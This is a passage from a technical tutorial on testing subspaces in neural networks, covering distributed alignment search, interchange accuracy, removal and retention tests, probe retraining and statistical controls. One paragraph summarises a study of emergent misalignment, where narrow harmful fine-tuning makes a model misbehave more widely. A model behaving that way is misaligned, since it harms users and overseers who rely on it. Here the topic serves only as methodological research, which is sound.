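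Other pairs are less useful. If the base price is within its limits and the source price is too low, swapping either the first check or the final answer should change "yes" to "no", so the pair can't distinguish between them. Pairs that differ in a single variable always have this weakness, because changing that variable turns the base's answer into the source's. Their advantage is that few other differences can interfere. Studies of grammar often use such pairs; *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is one example.

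### Training the rotation

For one variable, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the network's weights and choose a layer, a token position and a rank k.
2. Run the network on the source prompt and record the activation there.
3. Run the network on the base prompt up to the same place. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated activation with the source's, and rotate back.
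4. Let the remaining layers run, and read off the probability of the counterfactual answer.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to raise this probability, and repeat with new pairs.

The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over n pairs:

L(R) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(y\* | base, source, R),

where y\* is the counterfactual answer and p is its probability after the swap. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 after the swap in the price example, that pair contributes 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.95, it contributes 0.05.

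Suppose Alpaca represented the two checks along two perpendicular directions, with 1 for a passed check and −1 for a failed one. The base is at (−1, 1) and the source at (1, −1). Swapping along the first direction gives (1, 1), so both checks pass. Swapping along the diagonal between the two directions changes nothing, because both points have coordinate zero on it. Training would therefore have to rotate the swapped direction away from the diagonal and towards the first check's direction.

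When an algorithm has several variables, each needs its own block of rotated coordinates. A single base run can then take the value of one variable from one source input and the value of another from a second source input. This tests whether the network combines the variables as the algorithm does.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

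IIA = (number of swaps that give y\*) / (number of swaps tried).

Like ordinary accuracy, IIA needs a baseline. If a swap should leave the answer unchanged on 60 per cent of pairs, a subspace with no effect scores about 0.60 when the network answers the base prompts correctly. A random subspace of the same rank is a useful baseline. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, also trained a control for each subspace on the same pairs with the labels flipped, to check how much training alone could change the answers.

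Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100 per cent identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. A low IIA is harder to interpret because the proposed algorithm may be wrong, training may have stalled, or the network may represent the variable along a curve that no linear subspace captures.

### Keeping the directions orthonormal

The directions must stay orthonormal during training. The logic study ensured this with a QR step, and DAS studies have used three other methods.

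Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS, trained a full rotation matrix, using a PyTorch function that keeps the matrix orthogonal. For an activation with d coordinates, this matrix has d² entries, or 16.8 million for Alpaca's 4,096 coordinates.

At a fixed rank, most of these entries are unnecessary. The swap formula, h + UUᵀ(h′ − h), uses only the k columns of U, so rotating the other d − k directions among themselves does not affect the swap. Geiger and colleagues point out that a rank-2 subspace of a 512-dimensional activation needs about 512 × 2 numbers instead of 512 × 512. Recent studies often train only the k columns of U.

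The basis can also come from Householder reflections. Each one uses a vector v of length 1 to build the matrix

H = I − 2vvᵀ,

which reflects every activation in the plane perpendicular to v. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so a product of several is always orthogonal, and its first k columns can serve as U. For v = (0.6, 0.8), the first column of H is (0.28, −0.96), which has length 1. Gradient descent can adjust the vectors v freely as long as each is rescaled to length 1.

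None of these choices guarantees a good solution. Geiger and colleagues found that the starting rotation mattered, so they trained from three random seeds and reported the best result.

### Boundless DAS

Ordinary DAS needs a separate run for each rank a researcher wants to try. Boundless DAS, an extension by Wu and colleagues, learns the rank during training. It keeps the full rotation, since any number of the rotated coordinates may end up in the subspace, and adds a movable boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates.

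A hard boundary would give no gradient, because moving it slightly either changes nothing or switches a whole coordinate on or off. Boundless DAS therefore swaps each coordinate by a fraction between 0 and 1. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries l and r, the fraction for coordinate i is

Mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((r − i)/β),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a temperature that controls how gradual the boundary is. The rotated coordinate becomes (1 − Mᵢ) times the base's value plus Mᵢ times the source's.

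Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. With boundaries at 0 and 300, coordinate 250 starts with a fraction of 0.73 and coordinate 350 with 0.27. Many coordinates near the upper boundary therefore affect the loss, and its gradient gives the direction in which to move the boundary. At a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is almost exactly 1 for coordinate 299 and almost exactly 0 for coordinate 301. For evaluation, they set every fraction to 0 or 1, and the number of ones is the rank.

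Training doesn't minimise the subspace's rank, because the loss rewards correct counterfactual answers and has no penalty for size. In Wu and colleagues' successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 directions for a yes-or-no check. Much larger subspaces can still fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found subspaces for the carry in addition that filled about half of the activation but didn't transfer to held-out problems. A claim about low rank therefore requires training at several ranks, each fixed in advance.

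### First results: equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A) and (B, B) give "true", as do (A, B) and (C, D). One algorithm for this task computes whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Another stores the identity of the first of the four objects and makes all the comparisons at the end.

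The network had three hidden layers. With 32 units per layer and 16 directions per variable, the best IIA on the training pairs was:

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the first-layer results support the equality relations but not the rival. A search over groups of whole units, without rotation, reached only 0.60 for both relations.

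Each of these two subspaces had 16 directions, so together they filled the 32-unit layer. In a 16-unit layer, however, just two directions per relation gave 0.97.

The scores fall with depth even though the network answers perfectly, presumably because later layers have merged the two relations into the answer. Retention rises with depth, as in the logic study, where the required rank fell in later layers. A behaviour can therefore be easiest to reproduce in a late layer even when its intermediate steps are hardest to find there.

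The second experiment used BERT, an early transformer language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. The hypothesised variable was the relation between the two differing words, such as whether "dog" implies "mammal". IIA was 1.00 with 256 directions at layer 9.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside this subspace to find the identity of one of the words, and it reached an IIA of 0.98. The subspace held the two words themselves, and swapping it changed the relation because the words determine the relation. In the equality network, the same check scored 0.51, so that subspace did hold the relation without the objects. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that a subspace contains only the hypothesised variable. Training a second rotation is a low-compute way to look for a simpler explanation.

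### Four algorithms for Alpaca

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms for the price task, on which Alpaca's accuracy was 0.85. The last column below rescales IIA in the same way as recovery, with 0 at the approximate score of a random rotation and 1 at Alpaca's accuracy:

| Hypothesised variable | Best IIA | Random rotation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-limit check | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
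| Both checks | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Raw scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are less than halfway from the baseline to Alpaca's accuracy. The checks score slightly above 1 because some swaps corrected Alpaca's wrong answers.

In the search, IIA for the checks was high around layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, dropped at the next few tokens, and was high again at the final token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca completes the checks at the earlier token and later copies the results to the final token, where it produces the answer.

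On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the best IIA for both checks was still 0.71. Alpaca may therefore make the same checks on these prompts and go wrong at another step. The study was the first to use the method on a general-purpose model of this size, but the task was narrow. The team struggled to find a multi-step problem that the open models of the time could solve.

### Discourse contexts and the leakage floor

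More recent studies have found much smaller subspaces. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models keep track of an object that has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief or a memory. A prompt might state that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mention the cup again. They trained a subspace at this later mention to control which of the two colours the model gives.

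In Qwen2.5-3B, they measured how often a swap on held-out prompts changed the answer to the painting's colour:

| Subspace swapped at layer 34 | Share of answers changed | Share of the gap above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Random, rank 1 | 0.583 | 0 |
| Difference of means, rank 1 | 0.583 | 0 |
| Trained, rank 1 | 0.883 | 0.72 |
| Trained, rank 2 | 0.967 | 0.92 |
| Trained, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 | 1 |

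The difference of means is a direction built by hand, by subtracting the average activation for one context from the average for the other. It did no better than a random direction, which still changed 58.3 per cent of the answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to leakage, because a full-strength swap along any direction introduces some of the painting's colour. They therefore count only improvement over that rate as evidence.

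Averaged over three seeds, swapping along the trained rank-1 subspace changed 96 per cent of the answers, compared with 59 per cent for the difference of means and 56 per cent for the random direction. However, a single random direction can be a misleading baseline. In a related test that added a direction instead of swapping along it, three random directions at one layer changed between 2 and 57 per cent of answers. Comparing against only the 2 per cent direction could have made an ordinary result look strong.

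Layer 34 is close to the end of a 36-layer model, where low rank is easy to achieve. Results from two other models are more convincing in this respect because they come from layers nearer the middle. A single trained direction changed every answer at layer 19 of 32 in Pythia-2.8b and at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3-3B, compared with baselines of 0.58 and 0.70. However, each result comes from one seed.

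Steele and colleagues also showed that the choice of counterfactual label determines which subspace training finds. They added a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben, then trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the person. In Qwen, swapping the first changed every reported colour but never the person, while swapping the second changed every person but only 32 per cent of the colours. Both swaps acted on the same token, so calling either subspace simply "the colour" would have been wrong.

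### Sets of letters in an algebra task

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on made-up multiplication tables (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025). Each prompt lists products such as "ab = c", and the letters stand for different elements in every prompt, so the model can't memorise their meanings. One way to complete a new product is to list the letters that belong to the same group, then eliminate those that earlier products rule out.

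The hypothesis has two variables, the group of letters and the set of letters ruled out. Suppose the source prompt has the group {a, b, c, d} and rules out {a, b, c}, so its answer is d. The base prompt has the group {b, c, d, e} and rules out {b, c, d}, so its answer is e. Combining the source's group with the letters ruled out in the base leaves a, which is the answer to neither prompt, so a subspace that only transferred the source prompt's answer couldn't produce it.

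To find a suitable location and rank, Todd and colleagues trained subspaces on the outputs of the attention module, the multi-layer perceptron and the full layer, for every layer and at ten ranks from 2 to 32. Most locations gave little control over the group. Subspaces at the input to the last attention module reached about 70 per cent accuracy, while those at its output reached 99.9 per cent with about 16 directions. This sharp improvement suggests that the module completes the set.

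The model's vocabulary also has 16 letters. This is consistent with a subspace that represents each letter with one direction, but also with one that merely raises or lowers each letter's final score, since little computation remains after the last attention module. Probes trained inside the subspace had an average cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the directions that set those scores, so the subspace is related to the output scores but is not simply a copy of them.

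Accuracy for the eliminated-letter subspace levelled off at about 75 per cent. Almost all the failures involved an identity element, which leaves any letter it multiplies unchanged. When Todd and colleagues excluded problems involving identity elements, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent on the remaining problems, which made up 71 per cent of the held-out data. Separate experiments showed that the model handles identity elements differently, so the lower accuracy reflected a real limit of the hypothesis.

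### When several hypotheses succeed

High IIA for one hypothesis doesn't rule out competing hypotheses. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models short passages in which, for example, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", then asked for the technician's pronoun. A model might use the pronoun given for the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or default to the stereotypical "he". The team trained a Boundless DAS subspace for each of these strategies.

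The three subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93, 0.95 and 1.00 on pairs designed to isolate the first mechanism. All three could control the answer, so the scores alone don't show which one the model normally uses.

Trinley and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula and fitted it to the model's pronoun probabilities. The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.915. Dropping the first mechanism didn't change this, but dropping the other two lowered it to 0.700. The comparison is indirect because the formula used swaps of whole activations, not the trained subspaces. Still, it suggests that a mechanism can score 0.93 in swap tests and add almost nothing to an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour.

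### How the claim differs from one based on retention

Swapping and retention can use the same number of directions at the same layer and still support different claims:

| | Swap | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher specifies | An algorithm and one of its variables | A set of prompts |
| Training target | The algorithm's counterfactual answer | The intact network's output probabilities |
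| The rest of the activation | Stays as the base prompt produced it | Takes its value from the reference activation |
| What success supports | The directions carry that variable's effect on the answer | The directions carry enough to reproduce the behaviour |
| What success leaves open | Whether the directions suffice on their own | What the directions encode |

Neither result implies the other, as in the earlier example of adding three numbers. In the price task, a subspace for the lower-limit check could pass every swap test but fail the retention test, and a subspace for the final answer could pass the retention test but fail the swap tests.

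The objectives also treat the network's mistakes differently. Retention rewards reproducing them. DAS usually takes its labels from an algorithm that is always right, so a network that is often wrong will get a lower IIA even if it uses that algorithm most of the time. An algorithm that also predicted the mistakes would avoid this but would be harder to write.

Swapping an activation's components along a few directions disturbs it less than keeping only those components would. But the resulting activation combines parts from two inputs and may still be one that the network never produces, and the swap may change the answer through a path the network doesn't normally use. Training the subspace adds another risk, because a flexible enough search can find directions that control the answer even in an untrained network.

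### Choosing between them

Retention is the better choice when nobody has a good hypothesis about the intermediate steps, or when the aim is to reproduce a whole behaviour, errors included. Kean and Boix-Adsera say their method differs from DAS mainly in that it doesn't need labels or hypothesised variables. Retention also tests more directly whether a few coordinates are enough to predict what the network will do.

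DAS is better for finding out what a subspace represents, as long as the researcher can state the variable precisely and construct input pairs for which competing hypotheses predict different answers. Such pairs are easy to produce for arithmetic, grammar and templated logic, but much harder for a behaviour such as giving tactful advice, where no algorithm specifies the counterfactual answer.

The two methods also work well in sequence. Retention can identify a layer and a small subspace, and swaps within that subspace can then test what information it encodes. In the logic study, modus ponens and modus tollens are both valid but differ in both of the properties that determine validity. One of these properties is whether the fact affirms or denies something. Changing only that property turns modus ponens into denying the antecedent, which is invalid.

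A researcher could train a second rotation inside Qwen's two retained coordinates, as Geiger and colleagues did inside their entailment subspace, and look for a direction that changes the answer to "invalid" when swapped from modus tollens into modus ponens. If the coordinates hold only a verdict, no such direction should exist, because both arguments have the verdict "valid". A direction that reliably changed the answer on held-out pairs, and did so more often than random directions, would be evidence that the subspace still holds the separate pieces of information the model uses to compute the verdict.

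## Testing whether a subspace is sufficient, necessary and specific

A candidate subspace needs the same tests whether it came from PCA, gradients, training on the network's outputs or swapping. A researcher would:

1. Retain the subspace on held-out prompts for the target behaviour and compute recovery.
2. Remove the same subspace, without refitting it, and compute recovery again.
3. Repeat both interventions on other behaviours, including some with the same answer format.
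4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with many random subspaces of the same rank.
5. Repeat them again with the top principal components, also at the same rank.

The layer, token positions and reference activation stay fixed throughout, so only the directions differ. Repeating all the tests with a second reference activation is also worthwhile. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main experiments with means instead of zeros. One can draw a random subspace of rank k by filling a matrix of k columns with normally distributed numbers and taking its QR decomposition.

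In the table, "kept" means recovery near 1 and "lost" means recovery near 0.

| Target, subspace retained | Target, subspace removed | Other behaviours, subspace removed | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Lost | Kept | The subspace is sufficient, necessary and specific, relative to the behaviours tested |
| Kept | Lost | Lost | It is sufficient and necessary, but other behaviours share it, as they would an answer format |
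| Kept | Kept | Kept | It is sufficient, but the rest of the activation is sufficient too |
| Lost | Lost | Kept | It is a necessary part of something larger |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | The network needs it in general, so the result says little about the target |
| Lost | Kept | Kept | There is no evidence that the target depends on it |

A low-rank random subspace usually produces the last row. If the random subspaces or principal components produce the same row as the candidate, the result is not evidence of anything specific to the candidate.

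### Two copies of the same information

Suppose an activation holds the same value twice, h = (y, y), where y is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The network answers "yes" if the two coordinates add up to more than zero and "no" otherwise. Removed coordinates are replaced with their values in the reference activation, (0, 0). Keeping only the first coordinate gives (y, 0), and removing only the first gives (0, y). Both sums have the same sign as the original, so every answer is unchanged. The same holds for the second coordinate. Removing both makes the network answer "no" to everything.

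The outcome depends on which direction the search returns. For a direction at an angle θ to the first axis, the coordinates add up to (1 + sin 2θ)y after retention and (1 − sin 2θ)y after removal. At 45 degrees these are 2y and 0, so the diagonal is both sufficient and necessary. Scoring the search on accuracy does not favour the diagonal over the first coordinate, but scoring it on KL divergence does, because only the diagonal restores the intact sum of 2y and, with it, the network's confidence. This may partly explain why the logic subspaces, which Kean and Boix-Adsera trained on KL divergence, also passed the removal test.

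Removing a subspace is the same as retaining everything else, so if removal doesn't change the behaviour, the remaining directions are sufficient as a group. To find out how few of them are enough, the researcher can repeat the search with the candidate subspace's directions excluded. If this search finds a second small subspace that is also sufficient, removing both together is a fairer test of whether the behaviour needs the information they share.

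### Retraining a probe after removal

Removing a set of directions tests whether the network needs those directions, not whether it needs the information they carry. *Refit the Probe* uses the same two-copy activation, but with a network that reads only one of the coordinates. If the network reads the first, removing that coordinate destroys the answer even though y is still present in the second. If the network reads the second, removing the first has no effect, even though the network may depend on y completely. Neither result shows whether the network could do without y, because y is still in the layer in both cases.

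Training a new probe on the activations after removing the subspace shows whether the information is still linearly decodable. A frozen probe, trained before the removal, only shows whether the removal disturbed the particular weighted sum it had learned.

*Refit the Probe* ran this check on 60 small networks that tracked the parity of a binary string, the product of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. In 58 of them, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy after the single direction the original had found was removed. The study then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a set limit.

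For parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which suggested that the networks hardly used that direction. Removing the whole set of directions reduced their above-chance accuracy by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of equal rank reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent.

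Even this procedure can leave information behind. In many networks, a probe still beat chance after 100 removals from a 128-coordinate layer. In one network tracking parity, 23 removals reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, about chance, yet the network still solved the task. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form that the probes could not detect and the procedure could not remove.

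Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar gap between frozen and retrained probes in full-sized language models. They built a rank-10 subspace from the average activation for each of eleven languages, using translated maths problems, and removed it from activations on a different set of problems. Probes then had to identify the language:

| Model | Frozen probe, language subspace removed | Frozen probe, principal components removed | Frozen probe, random subspace removed | Retrained probe, language subspace removed |
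|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% | 100% |

Retrained probes still identified the language with more than 99.7 per cent accuracy after the language subspace was removed, at every layer, rank and removal strength tested; chance is about 9 per cent. Removing principal components computed without language labels lowered the frozen probe's accuracy about as much as removing the language subspace did. Without these two results, one would conclude from the frozen probe and the random control that the language subspace held most of the language information in three of the four models.

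This is less surprising given that language subspaces of this rank held only 24 to 46 per cent of the squared difference between two translations of the same problem. Those figures are for the second set of problems, at the middle layers where the overlap was smallest. A new probe could use the rest of the difference. Punglia and colleagues edited each layer in isolation for these tests and didn't run the later layers, so the probe results don't show whether the models use the surviving information.

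### Needed but not enough

In the opposite case to redundancy, a behaviour combines several pieces of information and the candidate subspace holds only some of them. Examples are the subspace for x + y in the earlier addition task and Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace on multi-step deduction.

The natural next step is to keep the candidate fixed and train extra directions alongside it until retention succeeds. If two more directions are enough, the candidate was a large part of a compact mechanism. If hundreds are needed, the candidate may be a small input to a computation spread over much of the layer.

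Failure on both tests can also have a less interesting cause, such as a subspace that contains one of the massive activations described earlier. Tests on unrelated behaviours usually reveal this, because removing such a subspace disrupts those behaviours too.

### What random subspaces control for

Removing random subspaces shows how much damage removal does when the directions are not deliberately chosen. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, used this control with models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The models attempted an unfamiliar assembly task in simulation after receiving three demonstrations. The subspace to remove came from the weights of a probe at layer 24, trained to identify which of four elementary actions was under way (pick, insert, remove or place).

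| Success rate of one model, OpenVLA | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace removed | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Probe subspace removed | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The caption to the figure for this experiment describes its numbers as "illustrative pending verification", so they can show how to read such a result but shouldn't yet count as evidence about robot models. The sweep also includes ranks 8 and 16, but a four-class probe supplies at most four directions, and Singh and colleagues don't explain where the others came from.

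Taken at face value, the sweep shows why testing only one rank is not enough. The effect of removing the probe subspace levels off at rank 4, while the damage from removing random subspaces (averaged over ten draws) grows slowly with rank, which suggests that nearly all the relevant information lies in the first four directions. Removing the same subspace lowered success on tasks from the training set only from 0.84 to 0.79, a loss of 6 per cent compared with 52 per cent on the unfamiliar tasks. General damage could explain this gap as well as a specific effect could, because the familiar tasks were also easier and general damage tends to show first on the tasks a model finds hardest.

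A random subspace of the same rank as the candidate is also a weak control. If the rank is k and the layer has width d, the random subspace holds on average k/d of an activation's squared length. For 4 directions out of 4,096 that is about 0.1 per cent, so removing them hardly changes the activation. Removing the candidate can do far more damage just because activations are large along its directions.

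*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares removing a candidate subspace with removing a random one. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave more widely. Removing the random subspace had 0.7 per cent of the effect of removing the candidate, but the candidate held a much larger share of the activation. The authors acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the effect is specific to the candidate or would also come from removing another direction the model measurably uses.

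For a single direction, matching the variance is simple. *Refit the Probe* drew random directions whose variance was within 20 per cent of the probe direction's, and removing them reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4 per cent. The damage from removing the probe directions therefore wasn't due to the amount of variance they held. At higher ranks, one could draw random combinations of the leading principal components and keep those that hold about as much variance as the candidate subspace.

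When a subspace's rank is a large fraction of the width, removing random directions also does a lot of damage. In the transformer that tracked bracket depth, removing 100 probe directions out of 128 eliminated 93 per cent of above-chance accuracy, and removing 100 random directions eliminated 59 per cent. At rank 32 the figures were 83 and 4 per cent, a much clearer difference even though removing the probe directions did less damage.

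### Principal components as a harder control

Comparing a subspace with the top principal components tests whether the search found anything beyond the directions in which activations vary most. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) report a case where this control changed the interpretation of a null result. They trained small transformers to work out where the holes end up when a folded sheet of paper is punched, with extra training signals that required the model to represent the state of the sheet after every fold. Before running the study, they predicted that this would create a separate subspace for the state, and that removing it would reduce accuracy more than removing a random one.

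Contrary to the prediction, removing the rank-8 subspace that a probe had found left the share of exactly correct answers unchanged at 0.882, to three decimal places. Removing a random subspace lowered it by 0.005, and removing the top eight principal components lowered it by 0.150. This last result shows that the intervention worked, that some sets of eight directions in that layer mattered, and that the test could detect damage.

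Gokul and Meher can reject the claim that these eight directions were more necessary than random ones, but they can't conclude that the model doesn't use the state of the sheet. They don't report retraining a probe, so the same information may have survived in other directions.

The prompts used to compute the components also matter. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had language models trace paths through small binary trees and used probes to recover each node's depth and its distance from other nodes. It compared the resulting rank-6 subspace with four controls, in increasing order of difficulty: a random subspace, the top components over all the model's reasoning, the top components over only the tokens that name tree nodes, and the entire activation.

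In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing the probe subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the general components and slightly less than removing the node components. This similarity is weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because part of it follows from the method. Dawes and colleagues fitted their probes inside the top ten principal components of the node activations, and any two 6-dimensional subspaces of a 10-dimensional space share at least two dimensions.

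If removing the candidate subspace harms the target behaviour as much as removing the top principal components, the effects on other behaviours can still distinguish the two. Components that hold most of the variance are likely to matter for many tasks, so if removing the candidate leaves other behaviours intact, there is better evidence that it is specific. If the candidate does no better than the principal components on either measure, searching for it was not worthwhile.

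### Choosing the other behaviours

The most informative comparison behaviours share as much as possible with the target. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* made such a comparison within ordinary text by removing the subspace for the number of characters in the current line and measuring the loss separately for tokens followed by a line break and all other tokens. The effect was large only before line breaks, where the count should matter. The paper adds that a subspace built from one feature may also carry others, but describes this as less likely for a count that is active almost everywhere.

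Another control is to remove directions that encode an obvious difference between the conditions. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) removed a subspace associated with how instructions change the judgement a model expresses, which made the underlying judgement readable under instructions not used in the fit. Removing random directions, the directions of highest variance, or the directions that best identified the instruction did not have this effect.

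A single score can also hide damage to the target behaviour. When Punglia and colleagues weakened the language subspace in Qwen2.5-7B during generation, the model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.8 to 65.8 per cent in their most accurate setting. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8 to 80.6 per cent, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 per cent. Showing the model worked examples in English, with no intervention, also raised accuracy and reduced use of the requested language. The gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that language information had been interfering with the model's reasoning.

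### The conceptual subspace

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied retention, removal and a form of swapping to a much larger subspace. They gave the models descriptions paired with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and then a new description whose concept the models had to name. In Llama-3.1-70B, they looked for directions that arranged the concepts the same way from layer 38 to layer 79.

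They set the rank with a permutation test. They shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times, which destroys any real agreement between layers, and kept the directions whose agreement exceeded that of 95 per cent of the shuffles. This left about 1,180 of 8,192 directions, or 14 per cent.

Retaining only the subspace kept performance close to the original in most layers, with losses only near the final layers. Removing it reduced performance more than removing random subspaces of equal rank. At the worst layers, the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1, so its probability fell to less than 37 per cent of its former value. But performance didn't collapse, and Xu and colleagues infer that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer. Removal also did less damage when the prompt contained more examples.

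The transfer test, unlike retention and removal, checks whether the relations between concepts in the subspace hold across different sets of examples. The authors took the difference between two concepts inside the subspace under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace found under another set, and added it there. On held-out concepts, this moved the model's preference towards the intended word almost as strongly as using the second set's own subspace, and far more than random directions. The relations are therefore at least partly independent of the examples in the prompt.

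The evidence that the subspace is sufficient is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues compared it with random subspaces but not with principal components, and they acknowledge that their method favours high-variance directions. A rank of 1,180 is also large for a dataset of 1,854 concepts. As with Bell's gradient estimates, the sample size limits how many directions the data can span, so a subspace fitted to the test concepts could contain most of their variation whether or not the network used those directions. Xu and colleagues describe using held-out concepts for the transfer test but not for the retention test.

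They repeated the interventions at ranks from 64 to 2,048. Keeping only the subspace gave close to its best result near the chosen rank, but the damage from removing the subspace was still growing at rank 2,048. The permutation test found the rank at which agreement between layers became indistinguishable from noise, and there is no reason to expect the behaviour to stop depending on further directions at that same rank.

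### Seeds, items and selection

Results can vary with the random start of the search, the training run that produced the network, and the random subspaces used as controls. Repeating one of these doesn't measure the variation from the others. The emergent-misalignment study used three fine-tuned models but drew its random subspace only once, so it has no distribution of control results to compare the candidate with.

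If a candidate subspace beats all m random subspaces, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(m + 1). With ten random subspaces, that minimum is about 0.09. A researcher needs at least 19 to reach 0.05 and at least 99 to reach 0.01.

Averages over seeds can also be misleading. In *Refit the Probe*, four Mamba networks lost an average of 46 per cent of their above-chance accuracy on parity, with a standard deviation of 40 points, but one of them lost nothing. When runs vary this much, it is better to report each one than to report a mean.

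Uncertainty over test items is easier to reduce because both conditions use the same items. Suppose a network answers 192 of 256 items correctly when intact, and an intervention turns nine right answers wrong and three wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 0.023. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.039 for this difference, but a paired calculation gives 0.013 because only the 12 items that changed contribute to it. Related items should also be resampled together. Punglia and colleagues resampled 250 problems 4,000 times, keeping all eleven translations of each problem together because they are not independent tests.

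The test set should include items the intact network gets wrong, at least in a secondary analysis, because accuracy can only fall on items the network originally gets right. On a task about finding common ancestors in trees, Dawes and colleagues found that 52 per cent of originally correct answers stayed correct after removal of the probe subspace, compared with 73 per cent after removal of a random one. But removal also corrected some wrong answers, which made the net changes smaller.

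Choosing the layer or rank by its test score inflates that score. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 settings, and the best improved the share of correct answers in the right language by 1.6 points. Even if no setting had an effect, the best of 37 with independent errors would be expected to score about two standard errors above the intact model. Punglia and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons and state that the best setting needs confirmation on new data.

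The choice of layer can affect the result even when a probe is equally accurate at several layers. In networks tracking bracket depth, *Refit the Probe* found several layers where the probe was perfectly accurate. For one architecture, removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 12 to 14 per cent at one of these layers but had no effect at the next. The study therefore decided in advance to use the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy was within half a point of the best.

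Finally, the number of test items determines how close to chance an intact score can be before recovery becomes too noisy to interpret. For an accuracy near 50 per cent on n items, the standard error of recovery is roughly

0.5 / [√n (a₀ − c)],

where a₀ is intact accuracy and c is chance, even if we know a₀ exactly. To bring it down to 0.05, a task on which the network scores 0.4 above chance needs 625 items, and one on which it scores 0.1 above chance needs 10,000. This applies to comparison tasks too, since a network that was already guessing will appear unharmed by any removal. Null results need a similar calculation. For one of their other comparisons, Gokul and Meher worked out that three training runs could reliably detect a difference of 0.010, when the difference they observed was 0.008.

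### Checklist

- Write down the target behaviour, the comparison behaviours and the recovery thresholds before the search.
- Use separate data for fitting the subspace, choosing its layer and rank, and the final test.
- Drop any task, including comparison tasks, whose intact score is too close to chance for the number of items.
- Retain and remove the same subspace, with at least two reference activations.
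- Compare it with at least 19 random subspaces of equal rank, and with some that also match its variance.
- Compare it with the top principal components from the task's prompts and from ordinary text.
- If removal does nothing, search again with the candidate's directions excluded.
- If the claim is about information, train a new probe after the removal.
- Report every seed, neighbouring ranks, and paired intervals over items.

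## When a subspace passes the tests for the wrong reason

A subspace can pass the retention, removal and swap tests even when the network normally carries the signal in a different subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check this by hand. It takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), multiplies the three values by the output weights 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

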